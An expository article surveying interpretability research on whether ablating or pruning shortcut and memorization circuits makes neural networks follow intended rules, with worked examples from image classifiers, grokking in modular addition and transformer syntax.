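# Can removing shortcut circuits make a neural network pursue its intended objective in new situations?

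## What it means to remove a shortcut from a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its designers collect examples labelled with the right answers instead of writing out the rule they want it to follow, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's answers match. Sometimes the network learns a rule that works on those examples but fails when conditions change. That rule is called a shortcut, and the one the designers wanted is the intended rule. Researchers who study the insides of networks have tried to fix this by finding the part that carries out the shortcut and switching it off. Whether the network then follows the intended rule depends on whether it learned that rule at all and, if it did, on how the two rules are represented inside it.

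Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a classifier can label most of them correctly by detecting grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that do well on ordinary cow pictures but fail when the cow stands on a beach. Grass is a spurious feature, meaning that it goes with the right answer in training but does not determine it. Test pictures from the same collection (in-distribution data) cannot expose the problem because those cows stand on grass too, so exposing it requires pictures from somewhere else (out-of-distribution data).

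### Why the training data leave the rule open

Geirhos and colleagues also built a toy version in which the candidate rules are easy to see. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to classify by position, and when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing.

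A rule based on position makes no errors on those training images, so the training algorithm has nothing to correct. In *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the paper in The Gradient, three of the same researchers conclude that there is no reason to expect a network to use shape rather than position. Something other than the data has to determine which rule the network learns. This can be the network's design (a convolutional network, which applies the same detector all over the image, could not have used position) or the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the same problem in medical imaging, language processing and genomics, where one training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently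 in use.

Disambiguating examples will help where more data of the same kind will not. These are labelled examples on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, such as a star in the top left. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small networks to say whether the sum of five integers is odd or even, on data where the parity of the largest integer usually gave the same answer. They then tested the networks on sequences where the largest integer always gave the wrong answer. One-layer networks averaged between 1% and 20% on this test when the shortcut worked for 70% or 90% of their training data, while guessing at random would have scored 50%. A score near zero indicates that a network is using the shortcut, so a rise from zero to 50% shows only that it has stopped doing so, not that it has learned the intended rule.

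Large language models still rely on shortcuts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from MNLI, a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. Models that answer directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance. They kept 14–29% on ANLI, a test whose writers set out to fool strong models and so left fewer superficial cues. To test whether memorization of individual answers explained these results, the researchers assembled 368 new items that no model could have seen. All eight language models still kept more of their performance on items in MNLI's style than on items without its cues. One model that reasons before answering kept about as much on ANLI as on MNLI, though that result is based on 400 items per task.

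In an agent that acts in an environment, the corresponding failure is goal misgeneralization, where the agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard demonstration, in which an agent in the game CoinRun ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin it was supposed to collect.

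### Weights, neurons, heads and logits

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. Most of the language models in later sections are transformers, which process text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). In a transformer, attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, and blocks of neurons called MLPs then process each position. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe how every head and every MLP reads from a shared channel and adds its output back into it. Because these outputs are added together, an experimenter can remove one from the sum and leave the others in place.

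At the end, the network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and picks the answer with the highest one. To turn logits into probabilities, the network raises the number $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. If there are two answers and one has a logit 2 higher than the other, its probability is about 88%.

### Masks and ablation

A subnetwork is what remains of a trained network when some of its parts are switched off. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) write it as $\theta \odot m$, where $\theta$ is the list of trained weights, $m$ is a mask of ones and zeros, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. For example, the mask (1, 0, 1) turns the weights (0.5, −1.2, 0.8) into (0.5, 0, 0.8). Swapping the ones and zeros in the mask gives the rest of the network, here (0, −1.2, 0). A mask can also apply to neurons, heads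 or layers, with one entry for each. A circuit is a subnetwork that, according to whoever found it, carries out one identifiable computation.

Switching off a component is called ablation, and there is more than one way to do it. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zero, while mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset. If a neuron's output always lies between 9 and 11, replacing it with 10 removes the variation, which is all the information the neuron carried, but replacing it with 0 also gives the later layers a value they never received in training. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call mean ablation "slightly more principled" for this reason, and *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that a zero can itself act as a strong and peculiar signal. The choice of method can determine the result: in the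 experiments of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits kept an accuracy of 0.14 to 0.68 when the researchers replaced everything else with its mean, but zero ablation reduced accuracy to almost nothing in the larger models.

That leaves the problem of finding the mask. A hundred components allow $2^{100}$ masks, too many to try. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, use gradient descent, the method that trains networks in the first place. They freeze the weights and give each one (or each neuron, or each layer) a mask value that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. They run examples through the masked network, measure the error, work out which way each mask value should move to reduce it, and move it a little. Left alone, this procedure would have little reason to switch anything off, so they add a sparsity penalty. The quantity to minimize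 is

$$\text{average error of the masked network} + \lambda \times \text{expected share of parts still on},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller subnetwork. Parts that do little to reduce the error drift towards zero. At the end the values have to become plain ones and zeros. The recipe in *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) starts every weight with a keep-value of 0.9 and keeps those that finish above 0.5.

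The examples used in the search determine what it finds. On data where the shortcut works, the smallest adequate subnetwork may well be the shortcut alone. If the data includes examples where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, the search favours parts that serve the intended rule. A mask search is also a form of training, so it can build an ability the network did not have. Cao and colleagues checked for this by running their search, with a small trainable classifier on top, on a language model and on a copy with all its weights reset at random. For labelling parts of speech, the subnetwork found in the trained model reached 93% accuracy, compared with 72% for the one found in the random copy. A subnetwork that performs a task is therefore weak evidence that the original network used that subnetwork.

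### Side by side, in series, or spread over the same parts

If a network contains both rules, the effect of removing the shortcut depends on how the network's components are connected. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) break circuits down into a few kinds of junction. The two that matter most here are junctions that add their inputs together and junctions whose output requires every input to be present.

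In the easy case, the shortcut circuit and the intended circuit run in parallel and their outputs are added, so removing the shortcut leaves the intended circuit to determine the answer. Suppose a classifier must label a photograph of a cow on sand as "cow" or "camel". The shortcut circuit detects sand and adds 3 to the logit for "camel", while the intended circuit detects the animal's shape and adds 2 to the logit for "cow", so the network answers "camel". With the shortcut circuit ablated, the logits are 2 for "cow" and 0 for "camel", and the network answers "cow" with a probability of 88%. For a cow in a field, both circuits favour "cow", giving it a logit of 5 against 0 for "camel". Ablation reduces the 5 to 2, so the network is less confident but still correct.

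Removing the shortcut can fail even here. If the network never learned the shape rule, both answers score 0 after the removal and the network has to guess. Other components may also take over the shortcut's role. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until an ablation disrupts the head that normally does the job. In one study, backup heads restored about 70% of the lost effect. In the cow example, that would put 2.1 back on "camel" against 2 for "cow", so the network would still wrongly answer "camel".

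The rules can also be in series, with one using the other's output. Suppose a network must say whether "The cat chased the dog" follows from "The dog chased the cat". An overlap detector pairs each word in one sentence with its match in the other. Every word has a match, so the shortcut adds 3 to "follows". A word-order check uses the detector's list of pairs to find that the cat and the dog have changed places, and adds 2 to "does not follow". The network's output is wrong by 3 to 2, just like the cow classifier's. But ablating the detector removes both the 3 and the 2, because the check no longer has any pairs to compare, and the score becomes 0 to 0. On other sentence pairs, where the check had been adding 4 and outweighing the shortcut, the network no longer gets the right answer.

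The experimenter could fix this by removing only the detector's connection to the answer and leaving its connection to the word-order check, which makes the score 0 to 2. *Circuit Breaking* ablates connections in this way, though the experimenter has to know, or find by search, which ones to cut. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) found a similar arrangement among the attention heads of the language model BERT.

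The two rules can also be spread over the same components. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things; *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. A leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explores. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a combination of neurons, and the combinations overlap. For example, the shortcut might use neurons A and B in the proportions (0.8, 0.6), and the intended rule might use them in the proportions (0.6, −0.8). When the shortcut has strength 3 and the intended rule has strength 2, neuron A outputs 3.6 and neuron B outputs 0.2. Zeroing A reduces the shortcut's score to 0.12 and the intended rule's to −0.16. Zeroing B instead leaves them at 2.88 and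 2.16. The shortcut scores higher in both cases, so the network still gives the wrong answer, and no mask over these two neurons can fix it.

How common such sharing is depends on the size of the parts. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models. At the level of whole heads and MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did (5.4 points with a second method of finding circuits). At the level of single neurons the gap was 27 to 29 points, so those circuits were far more specific. But they also varied between examples. Only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a given example belonged to the set that recurred in at least half of the examples. None of these tasks was a shortcut, but an experimenter looking for one faces the same choice between heads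 and MLPs that serve many tasks and neurons that differ from one example to the next.

Lepori and colleagues test whether circuits are separable or tangled by collecting examples that depend on only one of two rules. If the rules are separable, the subnetwork for one rule does better on that rule's examples, and removing it from the network lowers accuracy on those examples but not on the others. If the rules are tangled, accuracy falls about equally on both kinds of example. Many of their vision and language models had separable parts, though the separation was rarely clean. Their rules were two halves of a single task (whether one shape is inside the other and whether they touch), so the result is encouraging for shortcut removal but doesn't test it directly. Training may also change what a circuit does. In Chou and Hoang's two-layer networks, an attention head that first served the shortcut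 often came to serve the intended rule as well, and removing it at that stage lowered accuracy on both kinds of example.

### What counts as success

Removing a shortcut should at least keep accuracy on in-distribution data about the same and raise accuracy on out-of-distribution data. These two measurements are not enough to show that the shortcut was removed. On a two-answer test where the shortcut is always wrong, a network so damaged that it answers at random will rise from near 0% accuracy to 50%.

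Removing random components helps to test whether an improvement is specific to the supposed shortcut circuit. Li and Subramani randomly remove the same number of components, of the same types, from outside the circuit. If this gives a similar improvement, the original improvement wasn't specific to that circuit.

Retraining is a harder comparison for shortcut removal, because locating a shortcut usually takes disambiguating examples, and anyone who has those could train on them instead. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) leave the network unchanged and average its predictions over edited versions of the input. They prove that the best weights for this average depend on the training distribution, and that in general nobody can recover them from the trained model and unlabelled test data. This suggests that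 there is no general way to avoid needing extra information. The proof does not cover ablation, but ablation seems to face much the same difficulty, because someone has to know which correlation is spurious. In their experiments, the method came close to, but did not match, models retrained on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the answer. To be worth using, removal has to reach higher accuracy than that kind of retraining, or need fewer labels or less computation.

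The result should also hold over several random seeds. Chou and Hoang's 30 networks shared the same design and mix of data, but only 23 reached perfect accuracy on the test where the shortcut fails. A circuit found in one network may not exist in another trained from a different seed. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares two seeds of one architecture on a retrieval task. One network used only first-layer heads and scored 0.33 out of distribution, while the other also used heads in later layers and scored 0.66.

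### Removing a behaviour is not the same as installing an objective

A network can pass all of these tests and still not follow the intended rule, because a test that breaks one shortcut doesn't show whether the network uses another. In the stars and moons example, removing the position circuit might raise accuracy on rearranged images to 100%. The network may then be using shape, or it may be counting white pixels, which works just as well until the sizes change.

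For agents, Langosco and colleagues separate the intended objective, which is the reward used in training, from the behavioural objective, which is whatever the agent appears to be optimizing. Behaviour is rarely enough to identify the behavioural objective uniquely. Their CoinRun agent could have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level, and only further experiments favoured the first explanation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines goal misgeneralization entirely by behaviour and does not require the agent to represent a goal internally. Under that definition, the most anyone can ask for is evidence that an agent acts as intended across many new situations. Claims about what drives the agent go beyond its behaviour, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged that nobody could yet demonstrate conclusively that a system had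 learned a particular wrong goal. The same doubt applies to a claim that removing a shortcut has left a system with the right goal.

Additional measurements can partly show how removing a shortcut changed an agent's behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores agents on both the intended goal and the suspected substitute, in levels where the two require different actions. If an ablation lowers an agent's score on the substitute without raising its score on the intended goal, it has removed a behaviour without replacing it with pursuit of the intended goal.

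## Separating memorized answers from the rule in modular addition

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as the hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 plus 20 is 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. A network can memorize the answer to each pair in its training data, or it can learn the rule, which also gives it the answer to every other pair. Modular addition is a favourable case for removing memorized answers because researchers have worked out in detail how small networks carry out the rule, so they know what should be left afterward.

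### Grokking

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the other 70%. It had memorized the training pairs after about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), but its test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported the same delayed jump in 2022 and called it grokking. The jump is odd because a network that already answers every training example correctly seems to have nothing left to learn from them.

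Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. It treats each number as a rotation. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ corresponds to $ka/113$ of a full turn, so adding 113 to $a$ makes $k$ complete turns and changes nothing. Rotating by $a$ and then by $b$ gives the rotation for $a+b$. The network scores each possible answer $c$ by

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

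which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. One frequency would not be reliable, because some wrong answers score almost as well. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network they studied most closely used five frequencies.

### Removing the rule's frequencies, or everything else

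A Fourier transform rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of waves. Nanda and colleagues applied one to the network's logits for all 12,769 pairs, removed some of the waves and measured the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. In four more networks trained from different seeds, removing the waves at the rule's frequencies raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers. Removing all the other waves instead lowered the loss to about 0.00000006.

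So the networks' answers depended on those frequencies. But this is a weak demonstration of removal, because the networks already added almost perfectly and removing the leftovers only lowered a loss that was already tiny.

Nanda and colleagues also took versions of the main network from earlier in training and kept only the five frequencies that the finished network would use. The loss of these reduced versions began to fall before the intact network's test loss did, and their accuracy was higher than the intact network's. For part of the long plateau, then, the network contained a usable version of the rule, but its memorized answers were interfering with it. Removing those answers at that stage would have made the network better at addition, but this would have required knowing which frequencies to keep, and Nanda and colleagues identified these from the finished network.

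They divide training into three phases. The network memorizes until about epoch 1,400, then builds the circuit for the rule until about epoch 9,400, while test accuracy hardly moves. In the last phase, which they call cleanup, the memorized components shrink and test accuracy jumps. Ordinary training therefore removed the memorized components without a separate intervention. Cleanup can also continue long after a network begins to generalize. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find shortest paths through graphs and traced the computation to a circuit of only ten parameters. Training seems to have reduced this circuit from a larger one well after the whole network was solving new graphs.

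### Why weight decay favours the rule

Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, a common addition to training that penalizes large weights. With weight decay, the training algorithm minimizes

$$\text{average loss} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A network that gets every training example right can still lower its loss by raising the logits of the right answers, because that makes it more confident. But larger logits usually take larger weights, which increase the penalty. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that this trade-off favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that gets the same logits from smaller weights.

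Suppose the memorizing circuit and the rule's circuit can each give the right answers a logit of 10, but the squared weights add up to 900 in the memorizing circuit and 400 in the rule's circuit. The penalties are then $450\alpha$ and $200\alpha$. Both circuits give the same loss on the training examples, so the training algorithm can lower the total of loss and penalty by strengthening the rule's circuit and shrinking the memorizing one. If the rule is also slower to learn, the network will memorize first and switch later, which is grokking. Varma and colleagues built a small simulation with these conditions and changed one at a time. Test loss fell immediately when the rule was as quick to learn as the memorized answers, and it never fell when the rule was less efficient than memorizing.

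The rule should be more efficient because the memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the dataset grows. Each new training example adds an answer to memorize, but the rule already covers it. To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorize, and others on so much data that they used almost nothing but the rule. To produce a given logit, the memorizing networks needed larger weights when they had more examples, while the networks that used the rule needed weights of the same size regardless. The weights also varied a lot with the random seed, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some of those that used the rule.

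There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorizing needs smaller weights than the rule does. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorizing if its training continued on too little data. They took networks that added perfectly and trained them further on small subsets of the same pairs. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. That size did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. Near the critical size, the two circuits can end up about equally strong. Of 200 runs, at least 6 finished with middling test accuracy, including one at 83%. Further training on a small dataset could presumably also bring back memorized answers that an experimenter had removed.

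Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found the competing circuits among a network's neurons. Their task was sparse parity rather than modular addition. Each input is 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them, which the network has to identify. They removed neurons one at a time, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. Before the jump in test accuracy, the network needed a large, dense subnetwork. Afterwards, 6 of its 1,000 neurons were enough in three runs and 8 in the other two, so an experimenter could delete more than 99% of the neurons and keep the rule. The weights of those few neurons had grown rapidly while those of the others shrank.

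Even before grokking, a network may do a little more than memorize. Merrill and colleagues also trained transformers on modular addition. Before grokking, these scored above chance on new pairs, matching the accuracy expected from memorizing the training examples and ignoring order, so that a network trained on 3 + 5 could also answer 5 + 3. On modular division, where order matters, test accuracy before grokking was near zero.

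The competing-circuits explanation has held up, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, still uses it to explain grokking. Varma and colleagues admit that it is incomplete, because other researchers have seen networks grok without weight decay, though usually more slowly. They suspect that gradient descent itself favors some circuits over others in a similar way.

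### Pruning the neurons that hold wrong answers

In the networks that grokked, the memorized answers were correct, so a network's output on the training examples didn't show whether it had memorized the answer or calculated it. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) made the two distinguishable by corrupting some of the labels. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons to add modulo 97, using half of the pairs and giving 35% of those (about 1,650 examples) random labels. On these examples, a network that has memorized the labels gives different answers from one that calculates the sum.

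The network managed to do both. It reproduced nearly all of the random labels and still got almost every test pair right.

To find out which neurons did which job, Doshi and colleagues used the fact that the rule works through waves. If a neuron serves the rule, its weights should rise and fall at a single frequency as the input number goes from 0 to 96. A neuron that stores arbitrary answers has no reason to show such a pattern. They applied a Fourier transform to each neuron's weights and measured how concentrated the result was, using the inverse participation ratio. If $\tilde{u}_1, \tilde{u}_2, \ldots$ are the strengths of the different frequencies, then

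$$\text{IPR} = \left(\frac{\lVert\tilde{u}\rVert_4}{\lVert\tilde{u}\rVert_2}\right)^4 = \frac{\sum_j |\tilde{u}_j|^4}{\left(\sum_j |\tilde{u}_j|^2\right)^2}.$$

For a neuron with only four possible frequencies, strengths of (3, 0, 0, 0) give a ratio of 81/81 = 1. Strengths of (1, 1, 1, 1) give 4/16 = 0.25, the lowest possible with four frequencies. A mixed neuron with strengths of (3, 1, 1, 1) has a ratio of 84/144, or about 0.58. Each hidden neuron in this network has three sets of weights, one for each of the two input numbers and one for the output, and Doshi and colleagues averaged the three ratios.

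The neurons fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low. Doshi and colleagues then pruned neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest ratio. Accuracy on the corrupted examples, measured against their random labels, fell steadily, while accuracy on the test pairs and the correctly labelled training examples stayed high. Overall training accuracy settled at around 65%, the share of training labels the researchers had not corrupted.

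When they started with the highest ratio instead, the network still reproduced the random labels, but its accuracy fell on both the test set and the correctly labelled training examples. The drop on those training examples suggests that the network had memorized only the examples whose labels broke the rule, and used the rule for the rest.

This comes close to the easy arrangement, in which two circuits run side by side and the network adds their outputs. It also passes the two-way test of Lepori and colleagues, since removing either group of neurons mostly hurt performance on that group's own examples. But the network was already right on almost every test pair before pruning, so the change was in its behaviour on the 1,650 or so examples whose labels it had memorized.

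Doshi and colleagues could also get much the same result without looking for any neurons. They tried three standard training techniques:

| Technique | What it does in training | Effect on the two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Penalizes large weights | Nearly all neurons come to serve the rule |
| Dropout | Switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step | Nearly all neurons come to serve the rule |
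| BatchNorm | Rescales each neuron's output, partly by a learned multiplier | Memorizing neurons remain, but with small multipliers |

With enough weight decay, the network reached 100% accuracy on the test pairs but matched only about 65% of its training labels, because it gave the true answer even for the corrupted examples. It did this without being told which labels were wrong. BatchNorm had an effect similar to pruning, with the training algorithm choosing which neurons to scale down.

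The choice of technique mattered more in one-layer transformers and three-layer networks, where only weight decay fully stopped the memorization. With BatchNorm, these networks kept their memorized answers alongside the rule, and with dropout they mostly did poorly on both. The strength of the weight decay also mattered. When Doshi and colleagues raised it from 15 to 20 in the two-layer network, the network learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank towards zero. Still, for anyone who can retrain the network, a suitable amount of weight decay is simpler than pruning and needs no knowledge of how the network adds.

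### When most of the labels are wrong

Pruning whole neurons works much less well when there is more to remove. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add modulo 113 with up to 80% of the training labels wrong. Their neurons used ReLU, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero, whereas Doshi and colleagues' neurons squared their totals. At the highest shares of wrong labels, the unpruned networks did so badly on the test pairs that they seemed not to have learned the rule.

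Liu and Lu then filtered the weights by frequency. For each neuron they

1. applied a Fourier transform to its output weights and found the strongest frequency,
2. kept that frequency in both its input and its output weights, and
3. discarded all the others.

The filtered networks reached near-perfect test accuracy, even when 80% of the training labels were wrong. When Liu and Lu instead kept what the filter had discarded, the resulting networks still reproduced many of the wrong labels and performed poorly on new pairs.

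For comparison, they tried selecting whole neurons. They ranked the neurons by inverse participation ratio and kept the top-ranked ones, choosing the number that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of correctly labelled pairs. This helped, especially when few labels were wrong, but much less than filtering did. Ranking the neurons by the largest contribution each could make to the output gave similar results.

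In the mixed neuron from the earlier example, the frequencies have strengths (3, 1, 1, 1), where the 3 belongs to the rule and the 1s help store wrong answers. A mask over neurons can only keep the whole neuron, including the 1s, or delete it and lose the 3. The filter removes just the 1s, leaving (3, 0, 0, 0). When many neurons are mixed like this, no selection of whole neurons can recover all of the rule without also keeping some of the parts that help store wrong answers.

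Liu and Lu checked whether the rule was spread out in this way by combining the two methods. Filtering only the selected neurons worked considerably less well than filtering the full network, so the discarded neurons must have held part of the rule too.

Two results suggest that the network learned the rule during training, rather than the filter creating it. First, the filter forces every neuron into the wave pattern that the rule needs, but the neurons add correctly only if the shifts (starting points) of each neuron's two input waves also add up to the shift of its output wave. The filter doesn't change these shifts, and Liu and Lu found that they approximately satisfied this condition. Second, Liu and Lu replaced ReLU with a different function after training, without filtering anything. Test accuracy stayed the same or improved, while accuracy on the wrong labels fell.

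However, the filter depends on already knowing how networks solve the task, which seriously limits it. Liu and Lu knew to look for a dominant frequency because other researchers had solved modular addition on paper and taken apart networks trained on it, showing that they add with waves. On modular multiplication, where the useful pattern is not a simple wave over the numbers in their usual order, ranking neurons by inverse participation ratio brought no noticeable improvement. Ranking them by their largest possible contribution helped and needs no theory of the task, but it can only pick whole neurons.

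Filtering also worked less well in a transformer. Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in its final layer, which turns its internal state into logits. Accuracy on the wrong labels fell from 100% to 36.8%, test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, and accuracy on the correctly labelled training examples fell slightly, from 100% to 98.1%. Removal alone therefore helped, but it fell well short of fully separating the rule from the memorized answers. Liu and Lu conclude that networks may have to keep rules and memorized answers apart during training.

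### When the rule wins without intervention

Removing the shortcut circuit is unnecessary if the network ends up following the rule anyway. Whether it does depends partly on the circuits' efficiency, which determines which one weight decay favours in the long run, and partly on which one the network learns first.

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) separately measured how fast small transformers memorize answers and how fast they learn the rule in modular division. They timed memorization by counting the epochs a network needed to fit random labels containing as much information as the real training answers. They timed rule learning by counting the epochs until the network reached 99% accuracy on new pairs from the real task. They ran ten seeds for each combination of network size and modulus.

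Small networks learned the rule faster than they could memorize, so they did well on new pairs as soon as they did well on the training examples. Larger networks did both faster, but memorizing sped up more. Networks beyond a certain size memorized first and grokked later.

Song and Ye estimated that their transformers could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with about 55,000 parameters could hold all the training answers for a modulus of 113. Networks with well over the necessary capacity still learned the rule without memorizing first, so a lack of capacity does not explain why the small networks went straight to the rule.

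The size at which the two speeds were equal was a good predictor of the size at which consistent grokking began, meaning that all ten seeds memorized first. Across ten moduli, the two sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although consistent grokking began at sizes about 32% smaller than predicted. This gap changed with the training settings, so anyone using the method has to recalibrate it. Tests of network depth and the scale of the initial weights were inconclusive.

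Song and Ye also fitted curves to the two speeds and extrapolated them to larger moduli, which have more pairs to memorize. The curves implied that above a modulus of about 168 no network of any size would memorize first in every seed. This was roughly right, as they found five exceptions between 173 and 191 and none at 193, 197 or 199. Nanda and colleagues had similarly found that the gap between training loss and test loss disappeared once the network had enough data.

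In a related task, a small transformer sees a row of labelled items and then has to label one of them again. It can memorize the label of every item in the dataset, or it can learn to look the label up in the row, which also works for new items. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, found that the transformer memorized labels when the dataset had far fewer than about 10,000 items and learned to look them up when the dataset had far more. They explained this by treating the two abilities as nearly independent circuits that learn at different speeds and whose outputs are added together. Close to the threshold, the random seed determined which ability the network acquired, and few networks ended up in between.

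Stopping training early does not reliably produce a network that has learned the rule but not yet memorized answers. In Liu and Lu's networks, accuracy on wrong labels rose before accuracy on correct ones. This also happened briefly when they trained a network to recognize handwritten digits with 5% of the labels wrong. After one epoch it had fitted 11% of the wrong labels and 3% of the correct ones, but by the second epoch it had fitted 6% and 46%. Liu and Lu think the effect comes from training on all the examples at once and may disappear with small batches.

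### Why memorized noise is easier to remove than a shortcut

These addition experiments drew the training and test pairs at random from the same table, so each number in a test pair would normally have appeared in training, paired with other numbers. High test accuracy therefore shows that a network has stopped relying on stored answers, but it is still in-distribution accuracy, which a grass detector can also achieve.

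Random labels also differ from a shortcut because the network can't apply what it memorized to new inputs. A memorized answer to 100 + 20 doesn't help it answer 100 + 21, so random labels are more like the passages that language models memorize word for word than like a rule. A shortcut, by contrast, gives an answer to every new input, and that answer is often wrong outside the training conditions.

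The explanation by efficiency does not apply to shortcuts either. Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, which is why more data and weight decay together favour the rule. But a grass detector can label more cows on grass without larger weights. If a grass detector needs smaller weights than a detector of cow shapes, weight decay should favour the grass detector.

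## Two grammar rules inside one small transformer

To turn "My walrus does move" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary verb to the front: "Does my walrus move?" With two auxiliaries, "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" Someone who had seen only sentences like these could conclude either that the first auxiliary moves or that the main clause's auxiliary moves. The two rules give different results when a relative clause comes before the main clause's auxiliary, as in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

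Linguists call the correct rule hierarchical because it depends on how phrases nest. The shortcut depends only on word order, so they call it linear. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) looked for both rules inside the same small transformers.

Half of the 100,000 training examples are statements paired with questions, and both rules fit all of them. In the other half, the network only has to copy a statement. Some of these statements are like the one about the walrus who doesn't sing, so the training data includes such sentences but never the questions they turn into. In the out-of-distribution test, the network has to produce those questions and is scored on the first word. A network that follows the linear rule scores 0%, one that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, and one that guesses among the four auxiliaries ("do", "does",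 "don't" and "doesn't") scores 25%.

### The late switch to the hierarchical rule

Earlier studies had concluded that ordinary transformers learn the linear rule. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that those studies had stopped training too early, when in-distribution accuracy levelled off. Average accuracy on the out-of-distribution questions was below 40% at that point, but rose to between 80% and 90% with much longer training. Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking. It differs from grokking in modular addition, where a network moves from stored answers to a rule, because here the network switched to a different rule from one that already worked on every in-distribution sentence.

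Most networks of medium depth made the switch, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never did. How closely a network's computation resembled one that combines words phrase by phrase helped predict whether it would switch, while the size of its weights did not. Even the networks that never switched came to group words roughly as a grammarian would, so a network can represent much of a sentence's structure and still move the wrong auxiliary.

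The hierarchical rule's success is surprising, since "move the first auxiliary" looks simpler. Ahuja and colleagues attribute it to the training objective. Their networks averaged about 76% on the test when trained to predict every word of the statement as well as the question. With other objectives, such as predicting only the question, the average was no more than 60% in any setting they tried. They argue that although the linear rule is simpler for moving one verb, phrase structure accounts more simply for whole sentences.

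They tested this idea on a related task, choosing between "swims" and "swim" after "my zebra by the yaks". They wrote a hierarchical grammar, in which verbs agree with their subjects, and a linear one, in which verbs agree with the nearest noun, and scored each on its simplicity and its fit to the training sentences. When the training data had 120 sentence patterns, the hierarchical grammar scored better (a log-probability of −1006, against −1235), and the transformers followed the hierarchical rule. With only 12 patterns, a grammar with almost no structure scored better than both, and the transformers showed no preference between the two rules. This fits the explanation, but two datasets can establish only a correlation.

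### Three searches over the same 48 heads

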